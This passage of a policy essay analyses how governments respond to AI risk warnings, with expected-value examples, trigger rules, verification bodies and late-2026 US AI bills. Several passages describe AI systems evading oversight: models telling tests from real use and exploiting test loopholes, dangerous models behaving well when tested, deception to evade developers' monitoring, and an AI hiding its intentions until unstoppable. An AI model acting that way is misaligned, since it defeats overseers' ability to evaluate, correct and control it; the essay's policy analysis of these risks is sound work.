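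Two days is very little time to design a system of audits, so much of the work had probably been done before. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon found that advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. A sudden event can open a "policy window" in which they can try to get it adopted. Senator Mark Warner had proposed government testing of powerful models before OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in made his proposal more urgent without changing it, and he cited the incident as "precisely why" testing was needed.

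After an incident, policymakers therefore tend to favour whatever remedies are ready, whether or not they are the best ones. A power to shut down a model would help only if officials learned of the problem in time. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the same bill would also require companies to report certain incidents and keep records for investigators. Those less dramatic provisions might do more to prevent the next break-in than the "kill switch" in the bill's name.

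Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied such events in *After Disaster* (1997). Birkland defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or potentially harmful, concentrated in a particular place or group, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law within 17 months, after failing to agree on one for about 15 years. Hurricanes often did far more damage, but few organised groups pressed for better preparation, and Congress mostly discussed relief. An event seems to have more effect on policy when people are ready to explain what caused it and what the government should do. AI safety groups were ready to do this in July 2026, and several, including ControlAI, backed Lieu and Moran's bill.

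Kingdon thought policy windows usually close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, give up when they can't, or turn their attention to another event. Interest in the Hugging Face break-in lasted at least two months. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and NCITE repeated its demonstration of jailbroken models on Capitol Hill. But Coxon and Hubinger also gave their warnings that month, so it is hard to tell how much of the attention was left over from July.

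Focusing events can draw attention away from larger dangers that have not yet produced an incident, but they can also be evidence about those dangers. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that break-ins by AI agents will do $10 billion of damage, and a 2% chance that people will lose control of AI altogether, at a cost of $1 trillion. The expected losses are $5 billion and $20 billion. After a break-in, the official raises the first probability to 90%, which increases that expected loss to $9 billion.

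If such a break-in is twice as likely when people are going to lose control of AI as when they are not, the official's probability of losing control should rise from 2% to about 3.9%, and the expected loss to $39 billion. The incident should then add $4 billion to the expected loss from break-ins and $19 billion to the expected loss from losing control. An official who responds only by improving computer security has missed the more important part of the evidence. The demonstration of jailbroken models should leave the probability of losing control at 2%, because it would have looked the same whether or not people were going to lose control.

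Some dangers may never produce a small incident before the large one. A new virus can cause a limited outbreak that warns people about a worse one, but an AI system that hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped would give no such warning. A government that waits for an incident to draw its attention will be least prepared for these dangers.

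## Acting while experts still disagree

A government that cannot tell whether a warning is exaggerated can still act without accepting all of it. It can take measures that are justified either way, pay for better information, or pass rules now that take effect only if a specified event occurs. It can also set up a body to check experts' claims, or change the conditions under which experts warn. These responses address different reasons for discounting a warning, so it helps to know which doubt is delaying the decision.

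### Measures that are worthwhile on either view

Doubts about a warning's plausibility or its source don't matter if a measure is worth its cost even at the lowest probability any serious expert proposes. The $20 million reporting rule in the earlier example is worth its cost at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

Lawmakers have found such measures fairly easy to agree on. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (developers' plans for managing the risks of their models), according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government worried about overregulation and had opposed state laws. This agreement shows that politicians will accept these measures,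 but not that the measures prevent harm.

Such measures may be far too weak if the high estimate is right. Suppose a government has time to pass only one of the two measures below.

| Measure | Net result if the risk is 0.38% | Net result if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule: costs $20 million, averts 1% of the loss | Gain of $18 million | Gain of $280 million |
| Stronger measure: costs $2 billion, averts 20% of the loss | Loss of $1.24 billion | Gain of $4 billion |

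Choosing the reporting rule gives up $3.72 billion if the worried experts are right, even though the rule looks safe because it never loses money. If the sceptics are right, choosing the stronger measure costs about $1.26 billion compared with the rule. The stronger measure is the better bet if the government gives the worried experts at least a 25% chance of being right.

Passing a weak law can use up the political will for a strong one, though a government can pass both. When two members of Congress published a draft AI law in June 2026, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

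### When a study is worth its price

An official who finds a warning implausible can pay someone to investigate it. Suppose the official gives the worried experts' estimate of 3% a 20% chance of being right, and the sceptics' estimate of 0.38% an 80% chance. The weighted average is about 0.9%, just below the 1% threshold for the $2 billion measure, so without more information the official should reject the measure.

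A study that settled the question would lead the government to act in one case out of five, for a gain of $4 billion each time, so it is worth up to $800 million. Real studies are sometimes wrong. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever side is right, then in 100 such situations the worried experts are right in 20, and the study supports them in 16 of those. The sceptics are right in the other 80, and the study wrongly supports the worried experts in 16. A government that acts on all 32 results supporting the worried experts gains $4 billion 16 times and loses $1.24 billion 16 times, which averages about $442 million per study.

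| How often the study is right | The most it is worth |
|---|---|
| 100% | $800 million |
| 80% | $442 million |
| 60% | $83 million |
| 55% | Nothing |

The last study is worthless because even an alarming result would leave the official's estimate just below 1%, and the official would still reject the measure. The 80% study is equally worthless to an official who gives the worried experts only a 2% chance of being right. Before commissioning a study, officials should therefore ask which result would change their decision, because a study that couldn't change it would only delay it.

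If the 80% study takes a year, and by then the measure averts 18% of the loss instead of 20%, the delay reduces the study's value from $442 million to about $333 million.

Funding also tends to produce answers to the easier questions. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found that many tests of whether AI models are harmless mostly measured how capable the models were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. Some information may be unobtainable even with more funding, as participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week discussion found when they looked for questions that could settle their dispute by 2030.

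### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a rule that takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or incident. This addresses policymakers' tendency to discount distant risks, because little spending is required until the danger is closer. It can also win over people who find the warning implausible. If a rule would impose a $2 billion measure once AI systems reached some level, a sceptic who saw a 2% chance of that would put the rule's expected cost at $40 million, while a worried colleague who saw a 50% chance would expect real protection. Both could vote for it without first agreeing on the odds.

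AI companies already use voluntary versions, often called "if-then" commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. That year, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. So a trigger can work before anyone is hurt, at least when the company can still release its product with the required safeguards. It would be harder to get a company to follow a rule that required it to shelve a profitable model.

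The rule has to take effect early enough for the safeguards to be ready in time. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete research projects that would take an expert 160 hours, the length of project it can complete doubles every six months, and safeguards take 18 months to put in place. The rule must then take effect when AI can complete 20-hour projects. If the doubling time is four months instead, it must take effect at about 7 hours. Systems at that level will look harmless to many people, who will call the rule an overreaction.

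Lawmakers can also use incidents as triggers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state laws count some kinds of events as a "critical safety incident" only if they result in death, injury or loss of property. The federal draft of June 2026 dropped that requirement, which would let officials respond sooner. But it also left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. That is a serious gap, because such deception is one of the few signs of a loss of control that might appear before the harm.

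A trigger also depends on how accurately its test identifies dangerous models. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A model that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models detect the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, that chance rises to about 6%.

Vague triggers bring back the disagreement they were meant to avoid. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a November 2026 report, commissioned by California's governor, that called for the state to have the power to order emergency shutdowns if a catastrophe was imminent. Someone would have to decide whether a catastrophe was imminent, and the experts who disagree now would probably disagree about that too.

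### Bodies that check claims for themselves

Officials who distrust everyone with a stake in an issue can hire their own analysts to study it. The US Congress did this from 1972 to 1995 through its Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. The staff set out options and left the choice to Congress.

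One of its papers shows how such a body can also check an exaggerated promise. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter examined President Reagan's plan for a defence against Soviet missiles and concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it and then stood by it.

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had 143 staff and cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some Republicans thought it was biased. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. Legislators can close a body that depends on an annual budget as soon as enough of them dislike its findings or want the money.

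The nearest American equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the center harder to close, but it would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to assess models before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with the releases.

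People also disagree about whether the government should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues for a competitive market of independent verifiers, saying that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law.

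The reliability of verification depends heavily on who chooses and pays the verifiers. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) changed how factories were audited for pollution. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI models are harder to measure than factory pollution, but letting developers pick their own verifiers would create the same temptation to report falsely.

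The *International AI Safety Report* tries to earn trust through its range of contributors. More than 100 experts took part, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It also makes no policy recommendations. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, campaigns publicly about the dangers of AI, which could lead sceptics to discount the report. But the writing group included Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, who took opposite sides in the dispute over evidence-based policy.

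Agreement among so many people is a limited guide to action. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That conclusion is fair but rules out very little. An annual assessment also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the report said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By that spring, an Anthropic model could complete tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, with 80% reliability.

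### Changing how experts warn

Governments can also make warnings easier to trust in the first place, by asking experts to state probabilities and then scoring them. The most common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an expert believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*, the expected penalty is

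*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The expert cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Exaggeration therefore penalizes the expert by (*r* − *p*)². In Kartik's model, this kind of lying cost let policymakers correct for inflated claims.

Unfortunately, the penalty for exaggerating is weakest for small probabilities. An expert who believes a risk is 30% likely and reports 60% adds 0.09 to the expected penalty. An expert who believes it is 2% likely and reports 10% adds only 0.0064, despite exaggerating fivefold instead of twofold.

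Registering forecasts in advance stops experts from mentioning only their successes. Someone who makes 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, has a 99% chance of getting at least one right. A public register would also show the predictions that failed.

When experts disclose their interests, officials can better judge how much to discount their claims, including claims that there is little to worry about. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for a high standard of evidence in AI policy had not disclosed ties to companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. But disclosure can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to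 disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the people they advised did not lower their guesses enough to make up for it.

Confidential channels could bring in warnings from people who now keep quiet. Caviola and colleagues found that people were more willing to warn anonymously, and people also keep quiet for reasons other than fear of blame. Dan Hendrycks, who signed a statement attacking Anthropic in November 2026, wrote that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding (quoted by Hashim and colleagues). Hendrycks is not a neutral witness, but the pressure is plausible in a small field with few funders.

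Officials have little reason to believe a fully anonymous warning, because they cannot check the sender's expertise or interests. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected pilots' reports of near misses, and its analysts can call a pilot back with questions before they remove the name. Many pilots file reports, so one account can also support another. But a researcher who reports a distant danger at one AI company may have no one to confirm it.

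### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
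| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standards and approval | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards |
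| Latest step | Trahan outlined it on 19 November | Schiff announced it on 3 December | Sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December |

None of the three is law. July's original FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan is still negotiating with Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, came a month before the end of the current Congress. Bills that have not passed when the Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

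The executive branch is acting separately. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in replacing companies' claims with the government's own checks. Rep. Sara Jacobs said its aim was that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, which matters if the danger comes from AI that helps build more capable AI. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

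Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders to halt a model. In November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one-third. If he is right, there is at least a one-third chance that most of the act would come too late, even if Congress passed it tomorrow.

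The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability is well suited to cases where experts disagree, because a developer who is sure its models are safe should expect to pay very little. But it works badly for the largest harms. A company with $100 billion of assets can lose no more than that, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion loss than a $100 billion one. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on an earlier blueprint for regulation, called liability the hardest part to define precisely.

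### The case against acting

If the warning is exaggerated, people will bear the costs of these rules for little benefit. The costs may fall most heavily on smaller companies. A $10 million annual audit takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have had a similar effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors a week after the law came into force in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%.

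Supporters of the AI bills reply that the rules cover only a few large developers. The original FRONTIER Act set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and the June draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. These limits are a good answer to the worry about small firms, although a small firm could also build a dangerous model.

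It is a weaker answer to the worry that the largest companies will shape the rules. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", behaviour that Cruz called rent-seeking. A month later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could prevent stronger rules. If so, the suspicion about Anthropic's motives was partly right, but that is a reason to pass a stricter law than the company wants.

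Rules can also stop useful products from being made, and nobody will know what they missed. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles personal data, so rules for a handful of AI developers should do less damage of this kind. But those developers' models are used across the economy, and delaying one could hold up a lot of other work. In the earlier example, side effects costing more than $4 billion would raise the threshold for the $2 billion measure above 3%. The government should then reject the measure even if the worried experts are right.

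A mistaken federal law can also block better state laws. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a weak federal law would do less damage now than in June.

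Congress could make a mistake easier to correct by giving the rules an expiry date. This does not always work. Congress repeatedly renewed some of the temporary surveillance powers it created in 2001, which lapsed only in 2020. An expiry date can also end a rule that is working. If the rule prevents the harm, legislators will vote on renewing it after several quiet years, when the danger is likely to look exaggerated.
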